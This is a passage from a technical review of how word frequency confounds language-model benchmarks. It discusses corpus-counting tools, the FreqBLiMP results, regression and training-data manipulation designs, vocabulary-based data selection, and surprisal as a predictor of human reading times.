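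Counting words in generated text may also be unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs once per million words would be expected only once in a million words of output, so estimating its frequency would take many millions. Word frequencies in a model's output also differ from those in its training text, because developers train the model further to give good answers. ChatGPT overuses *delve*, for example, so counting its output would greatly exaggerate how often people had written the word.

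| Source of the estimate | Accuracy against true counts | Main problem for lexical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the vocabulary | Typically within a factor of about two | Most rare words are not single tokens |
| Internal representations | Within a factor of ten in 49–65% of cases | Needs open weights and known facts about each name |
| Generated text | Not reported | Rare words hardly appear |

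### Searching open corpora

When the training text is public, the main obstacle to counting words in it is computing power. What's In My Big Data? (WIMBD) is a search tool that already covers several popular corpora, including the Pile and OLMo's training corpus, Dolma. It counts how often a term occurs and how many documents contain both of two terms. The pair counts slightly overstate how often two terms appear together in training, because long documents are split into pieces and terms at opposite ends may never share a piece.

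Merullo and colleagues wrote Batch Search, which counts terms in the text that a model received at each stage of training. It can show, for example, how often a word had appeared in OLMo's training text by the halfway point. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors. For the fully trained OLMo, Batch Search's pair counts were extremely close to those from WIMBD, so WIMBD, the simpler tool, is good enough when only the total matters.

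Infini-gram instead builds an index that researchers can then search for any string. A search can combine several names for the same thing without counting overlapping matches twice. Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 large computers for seven days and about 100 terabytes of storage to index the 7.4 trillion tokens in their study.

All these tools count strings, so the researcher has to decide whether to add the count for *walks* to the count for *walk*, and how to exclude the word's other senses. Counting a word as a sequence of tokens, as Momen and Zarrieß did, can also include longer words that begin with the same tokens.

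Open corpora are useful even for testing closed models. A tester can run the same items on Pythia or OLMo and calculate ρ twice, once with *wordfreq* and once with counts from the training text. If the results are 0.14 and 0.15, *wordfreq* is probably an adequate proxy for that word list. If they are 0.14 and 0.30, a weak correlation with *wordfreq* in a closed model could easily hide a much stronger one with the training counts. The comparison is most useful when repeated separately for rare words, technical terms and each language, since a proxy that works for the whole list may fail in any of these groups.

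## What remains of the frequency effect when frequency is controlled?

Rare words still cause errors when researchers control for other differences between words, but the size of the effect depends on what the model has to know about the word. FreqBLiMP, a 2026 benchmark, tests the same grammatical contrasts with common and rare words. Accuracy is only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with rare words overall, but about 15 points lower on a contrast that depends on knowing whether a particular verb takes an object. Experiments that change the training text show more directly that including a word more often reduces errors, though only in small models.

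### Why existing items can't isolate frequency

Common words differ from rare ones in their number of senses, their length and the subjects they belong to, so a correlation between word frequency and accuracy over existing items reflects all these differences. Adding items makes the correlation more precise but doesn't separate their effects.

Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, describe a typical case in which frequency is confounded with meaning. English speakers accept *The meeting lasted one hour* but not *One hour was lasted by the meeting*. They may reject the second sentence because they often hear *last* in the active and never in the passive, or because the passive suits verbs whose action changes something, and a meeting doesn't change the hour. But verbs that don't express such a change are also very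 rare in the passive, so the two explanations mostly predict the same judgments.

Even absolute and relative frequency can be hard to separate. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested whether BERT picks the right verb form, such as *adds* rather than *add* after a singular subject. In grammatical but meaningless sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. A form that is common relative to its alternative is usually common in absolute terms too, so these figures don't show which kind of frequency matters.

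### Bands, matching and regression

Researchers have four main remedies, from weakest to strongest: report accuracy by frequency band, match items on other properties, adjust for those properties in a regression, or set the frequency themselves.

Reporting accuracy by band shows the shape of the relation but removes no confounds.

With matching, the tester compares rare words only with common words that are alike in other ways, for example when both are nouns with one sense and an eight-word definition. This is easy to understand and doesn't assume a linear relation. But it discards many items, and the ones left may be unusual, such as very common words with only one sense.

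A regression can keep all the items and adjust for several properties at once. For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual choice is a logistic model. If p is the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right, then

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × frequencyᵢ + β₂ × sensesᵢ + β₃ × lengthᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. Frequency is on the Zipf scale, and β₁ is its effect with number of senses and description length held constant. The item effect uᵢ allows an item to be easier or harder for every model than its listed properties predict, for instance because its definition is vague. The model effect vⱼ allows some models to be better than others overall.

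If β₁ is 0.3, each Zipf point (a tenfold increase in word frequency) multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.3, or about 1.35. That would raise a 40% chance of a correct answer to about 47%, but a 90% chance to only about 92%.

The item effects matter because several models answer the same items. The six models in the WordNet test gave 705,954 answers, but to only 117,659 items. Without item effects, the regression would treat all the answers as independent and make the estimate of β₁ look more precise than it is. The item effects also have to come from a common distribution, usually a normal one centred on zero. If each item effect could take any value, together they would absorb the effect of frequency completely, because an item's frequency is the same for every model.

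Researchers can give each model its own frequency slope to test whether better models depend less on frequency. They can also add a squared frequency term, in case accuracy falls among the most common words, and a word effect for words that appear in several items.

A regression cannot adjust for a property that nobody measured, and its estimates are imprecise when two properties are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard errors of the two coefficients are roughly three times as large as they would be if the properties were uncorrelated. More data would reduce the errors, but the estimates would still depend on the few words that don't fit the correlation.

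### Setting the frequency of the test words

For FreqBLiMP, White and Arase wrote new items for all 67 grammatical contrasts in BLiMP. They kept the sentence patterns, names and function words such as *the*, and chose new nouns, verbs and adjectives from three ranges of Zipf values: 3.5–5.5 (common), 2.4–3.2 (rare) and 1.2–2.2 (very rare). Each contrast has 1,000 pairs in each range, so the dataset has 201,000 pairs. The frequencies come from *wordfreq*, not from the models' training text.

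For example, one contrast tests whether a verb can be used in the passive. A pair built from rare words is *All fitters are lauded by most laymen* and *All fitters are toiled by most laymen*. The second sentence is ungrammatical because *toil* doesn't take a direct object.

Sentences with rarer words were much less probable. From the highest to the lowest frequency bin, the average log-probability per word of the acceptable sentences fell by 2.58, which with natural logarithms makes each word about 13 times less probable. Accuracy hardly changed, because a rare word usually makes both sentences in a pair less probable:

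| Model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |

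The median word in the very rare items is about 160 times less common than the median word in the common items. Even so, Gemma 4 31B, whose accuracy fell the most, kept over 90% of its advantage over guessing. Larger models were not consistently more robust to rare words.

### Where the losses are

The small average change hides large changes in both directions. White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, and counted a pair as correct if "Yes" was more probable for the acceptable sentence. The table shows the change in accuracy from common to very rare words, averaged over the six base models that could do both versions of the test. (A base model is one that developers have not trained further to follow instructions.)

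| What the contrast tests | Very rare example | Change, sentence probability | Change, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which verbs can be passive | *were lugged* / *were lolled* | −14.1 | −15.1 |
| Which noun *herself* refers to | *a bhikkhuni edifies herself* / *every songster edifies herself* | −9.9 | −17.9 |
| Which verbs can drop their object | *Shysters thieve* / *Shysters chasten* | −1.6 | −14.4 |
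| Gender of *himself*, *herself*, *itself* | no very rare example given | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | *A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes* / *chafe* | +9.1 | +5.0 |

The large losses are on contrasts that depend on facts about individual words, for example that *loll* takes no object or that a *bhikkhuni* is a woman. Agreement depends much less on such facts, and LongTail-Swap showed a similar difference between word meaning and agreement in much smaller models.

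Agreement may improve with very rare words because common words form misleading combinations. One common item begins *This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants*, and the model must continue with *has*, not *have*. *Sergeants have* is a familiar sequence, which may make the model more likely to choose *have*. The very rare version replaces *sergeants* with *zombis*, and *zombis have* is much less familiar. The typical loss of accuracy from such an intervening noun fell from 24.3 points with common words to 17.1 with very rare ones.

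The scoring method can hide or even reverse these effects. On verbs that can drop their object, the models' accuracy barely fell when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, but it had started at only 66.6%. With the yes/no question, it fell from 87.0% to 72.6%. Over the whole benchmark, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.7 points with one method and lost 4.5 with the other. A small frequency effect under a single scoring method is therefore weak evidence that a model handles rare words well.

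### Checking the rare items

Choosing rarer words changes other things about a sentence. White and Arase checked whether three of them could explain the loss of accuracy: the number of tokens, the familiarity of the word combinations and the clarity of the items.

The acceptable sentences average about 7.9 words in both sets, but 9.7 tokens in the common set and 14.0 in the very rare set. The researchers therefore paired common and very rare items with nearly the same number of tokens, separately for each model and contrast. The average loss in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, so longer token sequences don't explain it. However, only about a third of the items could be matched, and very rare words with few tokens may be unusual in other ways.

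White and Arase checked whether word pairs, such as a verb and its object, appeared in the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA). The corpus lacked 17.7% of the pairs in the common items and 86.3% of those in the very rare items. They conclude that word combinations don't explain the frequency effects, because accuracy fell so little despite this difference.

This is convincing for the losses of around 15 points but less so for the average loss. Among items with the same contrast and frequency range, accuracy was 75.8% for the quarter with the least familiar combinations and 78.0% for the quarter with the most familiar. If familiarity caused that difference and had the same effect at every level, the loss of familiar combinations between the common and very rare sets would lower accuracy by nearly 3 points. Accuracy actually fell by 1.5 points on average, so unfamiliar combinations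 could account for the whole fall, with their effect perhaps partly offset by the disappearance of misleading combinations.

Three native English speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 contrasts to check whether the items were clear. The researchers had chosen eight of these because models did worse on them with rare words, and three because models did not. For each pair, the judges picked the acceptable sentence or said they couldn't decide. The table covers the eight affected contrasts, and its last two rows give the average accuracy of nine models on the yes/no question.

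| | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges correct, when they decided | 97.7% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Judges could not decide | 15.6% | 21.4% | 32.5% |
| Models correct, all items | 90.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Models correct, items that judges supported | 92.6% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

If undecided answers count as failures, the judges' own accuracy fell more than the first row shows, from about 82% on the common items to 59% on the very rare ones. Unknown words were the reason for 1.8% of undecided answers on common items and 53.8% on very rare ones. On the three stable contrasts, the judges' accuracy stayed around 98% when they decided, even though they found those sentences just as unnatural.

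When the researchers kept only items on which at least two of the three judges had picked the intended sentence, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear items seem to explain only part of the loss. The 4.2-point estimate is itself imperfect, because the filter removes more of the very rare items and probably favours words that the judges happened to know, which may also be the words that models know best.

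Generating new items also affects accuracy. Although both sets use common words, six of the seven base models did worse on FreqBLiMP's common items than on the original BLiMP. The median change across all seven was −1.6 points, about as large as the average effect of making the words very rare.

The problem was worse in a first version from March 2026, which White and Arase made in *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation* by swapping words in existing BLiMP pairs. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.7% on the original pairs to 72.5% when the new words were common and 70.8% when they were very rare. Anyone who compared only the original and very rare items would have attributed the whole 8.9-point loss to frequency, although at least 7 points came from the swapping.

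Some results for individual contrasts also changed between versions. Accuracy on agreement between determiners and nouns, as in *this book*, fell by 3.6 points in the March version but rose by 0.7 in the September one. The two versions used mostly different models, so the new items may not be the only reason for the change. Results for verbs and their objects are more reliable, since accuracy fell in both versions, by 3.5 points in March and 4.1 in September.

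### Setting how often a model meets a verb

FreqBLiMP compares different words, so *loll* might be harder than a common verb for reasons unrelated to its frequency in the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training several models on different amounts of text containing the same word.

Wei and colleagues controlled the frequency of 60 verbs. They removed every sentence containing the verbs from a Wikipedia corpus of 2.3 billion tokens, then put some of the sentences back. They trained nine BERT models, each with a different number of occurrences per verb form (1, 3, 10, 30 and so on up to 10,000). The singular and plural forms were always equally frequent. The size of the corpus changed by less than 1%, and they gave all nine models the same test.

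The error rate fell steadily as the number of occurrences rose. The verbs and test sentences were the same each time, so the number of occurrences must have caused the improvement. BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples to distinguish singular from plural forms, although a single sentence such as *All of the dogs dax* is enough in principle.

The researchers then kept the right form's count at 100 or 1,000 and varied the wrong form's count. Errors increased as the wrong form became more common. Absolute and relative frequency therefore both matter, which the existing verbs could not show.

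The two effects also seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers to read from BERT's internal vectors whether a verb form was singular or plural. The classifiers did poorly on forms that BERT had rarely seen, so BERT had apparently not learned whether those forms were singular or plural. But making the wrong form more common did not make the right form harder to classify. BERT still had the information and predicted the more frequent form anyway, much as a model may produce a common word when the description fits a rare one better.

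The earlier *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) found a different result for nouns. It tested three models on ten grammatical tasks. Some nouns were consistently easier than others, but their frequency in two large corpora did not explain why. Both results could be right if most of those nouns had occurred often enough for the models to learn their grammar. Frequency would then matter mainly for words rarer than that.

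Leong and Linzen used the same approach to separate the two explanations for *last*. They trained models on altered versions of a text of about 100 million words. In one experiment, they made a normal verb much rarer in the passive. In another, they took a verb that resists the passive and gave it subjects and objects typical of a verb that allows it. They also added an invented verb, used only in the active, and varied its frequency and contexts.

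Both frequency and meaning affected whether the models accepted a verb in the passive, but neither fully explained the differences between verbs. A model learns about passives partly from how often a verb appears in the active and in the passive in its training data. General word frequency combines these two counts, which matters for interpreting the 15-point loss in FreqBLiMP.

### Choosing training text by its vocabulary

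Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, studied whole vocabularies instead of single words. They measured how well a training corpus matches the words of a benchmark with unigram cross-entropy, or UCE:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word *w*'s share of the benchmark's words, P(w) is its share of the training corpus, and the sum covers every word in the benchmark. If a benchmark consisted only of *heat* and *ice*, UCE would be 10 bits if each made up 1 in 1,024 words of the corpus, and 11 bits if each made up 1 in 2,048.

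UCE is closely related to the Zipf scale. When UCE falls by one bit, the benchmark's words are, on (geometric) average, twice as common in the corpus, a rise of 0.3 Zipf points. A UCE of 11 bits corresponds to an average Zipf value of about 5.7. This average is high because a word counts every time it occurs in the benchmark, so *the* and *of* weigh far more than *porcupine*.

Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes, up to 3.36 billion parameters, on four public corpora: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and OpenWebText, which they used only for the smallest models. Models of the same size were trained on the same amount of text with the same settings. The largest models were trained on three of the corpora, and ranking those corpora by UCE gave the same order as ranking them by performance on each of the ten benchmarks, although every model scored at about chance on one of them, MMLU.

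The best corpus depended on the benchmark. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had the lowest UCE and the best score on the science questions in ARC-Easy (73.7%, compared with 60.8% for C4). C4 had the lowest UCE and the best score on HellaSwag. General text quality alone would not produce this reversal. But the corpora also differ in subject and style, so the comparison can't show that word frequencies cause the differences in accuracy.

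The researchers therefore ran a filtering experiment within single corpora. They took the combined vocabulary of seven target benchmarks and ranked the documents in DCLM by how much removing each one would lower UCE. They kept the best 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of documents and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from each selection.

| Share of DCLM kept | UCE in bits | Accuracy, seven target benchmarks | Accuracy, four other benchmarks |
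|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.08 | 58.9% | 46.6% |
| 80% | 10.93 | 61.0% | 46.0% |
| 60% | 10.87 | 61.9% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 10.84 | 62.2% | 46.3% |
| 20% | 10.80 | 62.5% | 46.2% |

Accuracy on the target benchmarks rose almost linearly as UCE fell, by about 14 points per bit (r = −0.997), with no trend on the other four benchmarks. But UCE changed by at most 0.27 bits, and the actual gain was 3.6 points, which doesn't justify expecting 14 points from a full bit. With FineWeb-Edu, the slope was about 8 points per bit.

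Copies of test questions in the training text don't explain the gain. Kim and colleagues removed every DCLM document that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark, then repeated the selection and training. The filter still beat a random selection by 3.4 points, down from 4.1.

It is less clear that the word frequencies themselves are responsible, because a filter that removes documents also changes what the remaining text is about. Filtering by sequences of three words lowered UCE by 0.18 bits instead of 0.27, but accuracy on the target benchmarks was the same, 62.4%. BETR, which selects documents similar in meaning to the benchmark questions, lowered UCE by only 0.09 bits. At 14 points per bit, that predicts a gain of 1.3 points, but the actual gain on DCLM was 4.1. UCE may therefore work partly as a sign that documents cover useful subjects.

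UCE also fails to predict accuracy on grammar. Of the models with 1.33 billion parameters, the one trained on DCLM had the lowest UCE for BLiMP but got only 61.0% right, compared with over 80% for those trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu. This fits the small average effect of frequency in FreqBLiMP.

The experiment provides hardly any evidence about single words, because it changes the frequencies of thousands of words at once and measures accuracy over whole benchmarks. It can't show, for example, whether a model trained on more text about porcupines would be better at naming one.

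### What each design can establish

| Design | What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test words (FreqBLiMP) | The words in the items | The model and the grammatical contrast | The effect of rare words, including any other differences between those words and common ones |
| New counts for chosen verbs (Wei and colleagues) | How often the model meets each verb | The verbs, the test and nearly all the other text | The effect of exposure to those verbs |
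| New selection of documents (Kim and colleagues) | The vocabulary, subjects and style of the training text | The benchmark, the model design and the amount of training | The effect of text that resembles the benchmark |

Changing the test words takes by far the least compute, and it works for any model that a tester can run. White and Arase could test models with over 70 billion parameters, while the training experiments by Wei's group and by Leong and Linzen used small models. Changing the test words is also the right design for predicting how much a score will drop on a list of rarer words, since real rare words differ from common ones in more than frequency.

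Only the experiments that change how often chosen words appear in training can show that exposure itself causes a difference between words. Those experiments tested verb agreement and the passive, where the model chooses between two forms or two sentences. Naming a word from its definition is harder, because every other word in the vocabulary is a possible answer.

A similar experiment for the reverse dictionary task would remove every sentence containing certain words from a training corpus, restore a chosen number of sentences for each word, and test whether models trained on the result can name the words from their definitions. The experiment would need to vary the content of the restored sentences as well as their number, because a model may learn less about the word "porcupine" from a hundred sentences that mention the animal in passing than from one that describes its quills.

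## Does a frequency effect count against a claim of ability?

It depends on the claim. A general rule, such as making a verb agree with its subject, should work for rare words too, so a large drop on rare words is evidence that a model hasn't fully learned the rule. A vocabulary test is different, because nobody knows every word and failures on rare words are part of what the test measures. Word frequency and exposure also cast doubt on published claims that naming words from descriptions predicts reasoning ability and that small models predict text in a more human way than large ones. Controlling for frequency can change which model ranks first, but the known cases involve models with very similar scores.

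### Familiarity or ability

White and Arase say it is an open question whether models do well on grammar tests because they have learned abstract structure or because they are familiar with the words. Razeghi and colleagues had already questioned how far models generalise beyond their training text, based on their results with common and rare numbers. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), which re-examines BLiMP, argues that minimal pairs need careful control of length and word frequency.

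Other researchers treat the effect as a normal part of learning. Xu and colleagues suggest that rare words are harder for models to learn, but they still take accuracy on the reverse dictionary task as evidence of a general ability to infer concepts. Algayres and colleagues study the frequency effect itself, and built LongTail-Swap to measure how well models learn words they have rarely seen.

These positions mostly concern different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Multiplication is a general skill that applies to any number, whereas vocabulary is knowledge of separate words, so knowing what *muffin* means doesn't help with *harelip*.

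### Rare words are harder for people too

For the *Living Word Vocabulary* (1981), Dale and O'Rourke tested pupils in grades 4 to 12 on about 44,000 words and recorded the grade by which at least 67% of them knew each word. That grade correlates at −0.69 with the word's frequency in the Brown corpus, a million-word sample of American English. Pupils therefore tend to learn common words earlier.

Exposure is an obvious reason for a frequency effect. In a meta-analysis, Swanborn and De Glopper (1999) estimated that a pupil has about a 15% chance of learning an unknown word from one encounter while reading. If every encounter gave the same independent chance, a pupil would have a 56% chance of knowing the word after 5 encounters and 96% after 20.

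People also have trouble naming rare words from definitions. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read definitions of rare words to students and asked for the words. In several hundred cases, a student felt close to the answer but couldn't produce it, and often knew some of its letters or how many syllables it had. These students resemble the models that could name *unilateralism* only after Xia and colleagues gave them the first letter. But Brown and McNeill used only rare words, so their experiment doesn't show how much harder these are to name than common ones.

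The −0.69 for pupils isn't comparable with the average of 0.14 for models in the WordNet test, because Dale and O'Rourke's grade levels combine the answers of many pupils, while the 0.14 comes from single right-or-wrong answers.

Word associations allow a more direct comparison. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared people and three models on 490 English cue words. Each model answered every cue 100 times, to match the roughly 100 people who answered each one. People and models both tended to answer a rare cue with a more common word, and the tendency was stronger in people.

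Overall, though, the models gave more common words than people did. On (geometric) average, people's answers were exactly as common as the cue, while Mistral 7B's were 1.6 times as common, Llama 3.1 8B's 2.6 times and Qwen2.5 32B's 4.7 times. Some of this gap probably arises because the researchers counted each distinct answer to a cue once, and people's more varied answers included more rare words. For *beach*, people gave 30 different answers and Qwen gave only *sand*.

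The judges who checked FreqBLiMP also did worse with rare words on the contrasts that models had trouble with. However, the judges were allowed to say they couldn't decide, while the scoring always required the models to choose.

### What the claim predicts

One way to judge a frequency effect is to ask what the claim predicts for rare words.

| Claim about a model | Prediction for rare words | What a large drop means |
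|---|---|---|
| It can make any verb agree with its subject | Little or no drop | Evidence against the claim |
| It knows which English verbs take an object | Lower accuracy | The model doesn't know some of the rarer verbs |
| It can work out a concept from a description | The same understanding, but more trouble producing the name | Unclear without a further test |

FreqBLiMP's results broadly fit the first two rows, since models lost little accuracy on agreement but much more on contrasts that depend on facts about particular words.

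A drop in accuracy on rare words doesn't always show that a model lacks a general rule. The model may know how agreement works but not recognise a rare noun as plural. A tester could check this by explaining the noun in the prompt. If accuracy recovers, the model had the rule and just didn't know the word. A model can also show no drop without having the rule. If it always matched the verb to the nearest noun, it would make the same mistakes with common and rare words.

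The reverse dictionary task belongs in the third row because it combines inference with word knowledge. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence for separating the two. For each of 1,112 objects, they took each model's internal vector at the arrow in the prompt, just before the model names the object. They then assigned the object to whichever of 18 categories, such as animals and tools, had the closest average vector.

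This put 88.0% of objects in the right category for Pythia 1.4B and 90.4% for Llama 2 13B. The two models differ by about 2 points here, but by 32 points in naming objects. Pythia apparently worked out roughly what kind of object was described in many cases where it couldn't name the object. But the categories are so broad that a hedgehog and a porcupine both count as animals, so the comparison can't show whether the model had identified the exact concept.

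### Does naming words predict reasoning?

Xu and colleagues also compared the naming accuracy of their 15 models with the models' average scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC. Models that named more objects did significantly better on the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to infer concepts might account for the differences in reasoning.

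Larger models also named more objects (ρ = 0.76), so size could explain the link between naming and reasoning. If size also correlated at 0.76 with reasoning scores, and nothing else connected naming with reasoning, their correlation would still be about 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58. With 15 models, any correlation above about 0.52 is statistically significant, so a significant correlation doesn't rule out this explanation.

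The amount of training text is another possible cause. The table shows the six models with about 7 billion parameters for which Xu and colleagues list this amount.

| Model | Training text in tokens | Objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 60.1% |
| Falcon-RW 7B | 350 billion | 67.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 70.9% |
| MPT 7B | 1 trillion | 70.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 1.5 trillion | 72.5% |
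| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 73.0% |

Naming accuracy follows the amount of training text exactly, although the models are nearly the same size. A word that makes up one in 10 million tokens would occur 30,000 times in Pythia's training text and 200,000 times in Llama 2's. More text would also provide more of the facts and phrases that help with reasoning benchmarks. The quality of the text matters too. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, named 65.5% of objects, slightly more than Pythia 12B. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens that included synthetic text.

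Xu and colleagues reply that scores on two grammar benchmarks, BLiMP and SyntaxGym, don't rise with naming accuracy, so the link isn't just due to powerful models doing well at everything. This check is reasonable but weak.

First, the grammar scores hardly vary, so a correlation would be hard to detect. On BLiMP, 13 of the 15 models score between about 80% and 84%, while their naming accuracy varies by 32 points. The other two, both Falcon-RW models, score about 60%. Xu and colleagues suggest that noisy web text is responsible, but Kim and colleagues' models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are also web text, scored over 80%.

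Second, we would also expect this result if exposure explained the link. Accuracy on most grammatical contrasts depends little on how often a model has seen each word, so even a model trained on relatively little text can do well on them. Naming depends much more on exposure, and some reasoning benchmarks seem to as well. Ruzzetti and colleagues found higher accuracy on PIQA items with familiar phrases. The grammar scores therefore show that size and training don't improve every score equally, but they don't show that naming and reasoning are linked by something other than exposure.

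Xu and colleagues also found that examples of the naming task helped with ProtoQA, a set of questions with many possible answers, such as things people might forget in a hotel room. With 24 examples, Llama 2 13B's score for matching people's answers rose from 16.3% to 31.1%. But the examples also showed the model how to answer briefly, and without them its answers were often long and rambling. Xu and colleagues don't claim that these examples work better than other prompts.

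A better test would be to calculate each model's naming accuracy separately for common and rare objects. Vocabulary or exposure would be a likely explanation if only accuracy on rare objects predicted reasoning. If both accuracies predicted reasoning equally well among models of similar size and training, the case for a shared ability would be stronger.

### Why small models fit reading times better

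People tend to read a word more slowly when it is unexpected, so researchers use a model's surprisal to predict how long readers spend on each word. Within a family of models, the larger ones are better at predicting text but usually worse at predicting English reading times. This does not by itself show that small models process language in a more human way.

In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) trace this pattern to rare words. They used 25 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families, ranging from 70 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from four collections of English stories, newspaper articles and other texts, with 10 to 181 readers each.

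For each model, the researchers used a regression to predict reading times from surprisal and other properties such as word length and frequency. They then divided words into five groups by frequency and measured the prediction errors in each. Smaller models gave smaller errors overall, and their advantage was greatest for the rarest fifth of words in all four collections.

Large models had become too good at predicting rare words to match human reading times. For example, suppose readers spend an extra 56 milliseconds on *porcupine*, and the regression adds 4 milliseconds for each bit of surprisal. A small model that assigns the word 14 bits would predict the delay exactly, but a large model that assigns it 9 bits would predict only 36 milliseconds. The regression can partly compensate by adding more time per bit for the large model, but then its predictions for common words are too long.

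During the first 2 billion or so tokens of training, eight Pythia models of different sizes had similar surprisal, and learning rarer words improved its fit to reading times. After that, the larger models continued to get better at predicting rare words, and their fit got worse. They kept their advantage on rare words even when the researchers cut the context to nine tokens, so remembering more of the text explained only part of this advantage.

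Oh and colleagues offer two interpretations. Word frequency may slow readers down regardless of how predictable a word is in context. Or predictability may explain the slowing, but large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare words better than people do. The experiment doesn't show which is right. In either case, the better fit of small models is weak evidence that they predict text as people do, and large models fit poorly because they predict rare words too well. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) states the practical conclusion in its title.

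### Later work on reading times

Word frequency alone may be too simple an explanation. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times also depend on the statistics of short word sequences, such as bigram probability, which is the probability of a word given only the word before it. They argue that readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, so their eyes often have to move on before the brain has fully processed the context.

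They compared many stages in the training of the Pythia models. Stages at which surprisal was closer to bigram statistics also fitted reading times better. For the time readers first spent on each word of an English novel, the correlation between these two measures across stages was 0.967, but only 0.377 when they used single-word frequency instead of bigrams. The 0.967 is a correlation across stages, many from the same model, so it doesn't mean that bigrams predict individual reading times that well.

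How closely a model matches human reading also depends on which human measure is used. Michaelov and Levy note that better language models are better at predicting the N400, a brain response that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from the inner layers of large models instead of the final output. According to the summary in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026), early layers were better for fast measures, such as how long the eyes stay on a word, and deeper layers were better for slower ones, such as the N400. A large model's inner layers may therefore match human reading well even when its final probabilities don't.

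The pattern is also less consistent in Chinese. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens. For three of these models, the table shows how much adding the model's surprisal improved a regression's fit to total reading time. Higher values mean a greater improvement, but only values in the same row are comparable.

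| Reading material | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model was best for the novel and worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text could explain this difference, but small models did better in English even when people read a detective novel.

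Short word sequences don't fully explain the Chinese results either. During training, the largest model's surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount for the novel and the news reports. Its fit to the three reading-time measures then fell from its peak by only 1–3% for the novel, but by 24–41% for the news reports.

### Do the rankings change?

A different mix of common and rare words can reverse the order of two models only if one does better on common words and the other on rare ones. FreqBLiMP has the clearest example of a change in which model ranks first. The table ranks its seven base models by accuracy. Two columns use sentence probabilities at different word frequencies, and the other two compare scoring methods over all the words.

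| Model | Common words | Very rare words | All words, sentence probability | All words, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Gemma 4 31B ranks first on common words but fourth on very rare ones. Its 0.1-point lead over Mistral 7B on common words is too small to be meaningful, whereas Mistral leads by 1.7 points on very rare words. The order of the bottom three doesn't change, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.75.

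The scoring method matters much more than word frequency. The correlation between sentence probabilities and yes/no questions is −0.29, and Mistral drops from first place to sixth between the two. Someone choosing a model from these results would need to consider the scoring method before word frequency.

Rankings are more stable when the gaps between models are large. The six models that Xu and colleagues tested on both everyday objects and all of WordNet ranked in the same order on both, though all did much worse on WordNet. On the 200 descriptions by Hill and colleagues, Falcon-RW 7B moved ahead of Falcon 7B, but a difference of about 5 points on so few items could be due to chance.

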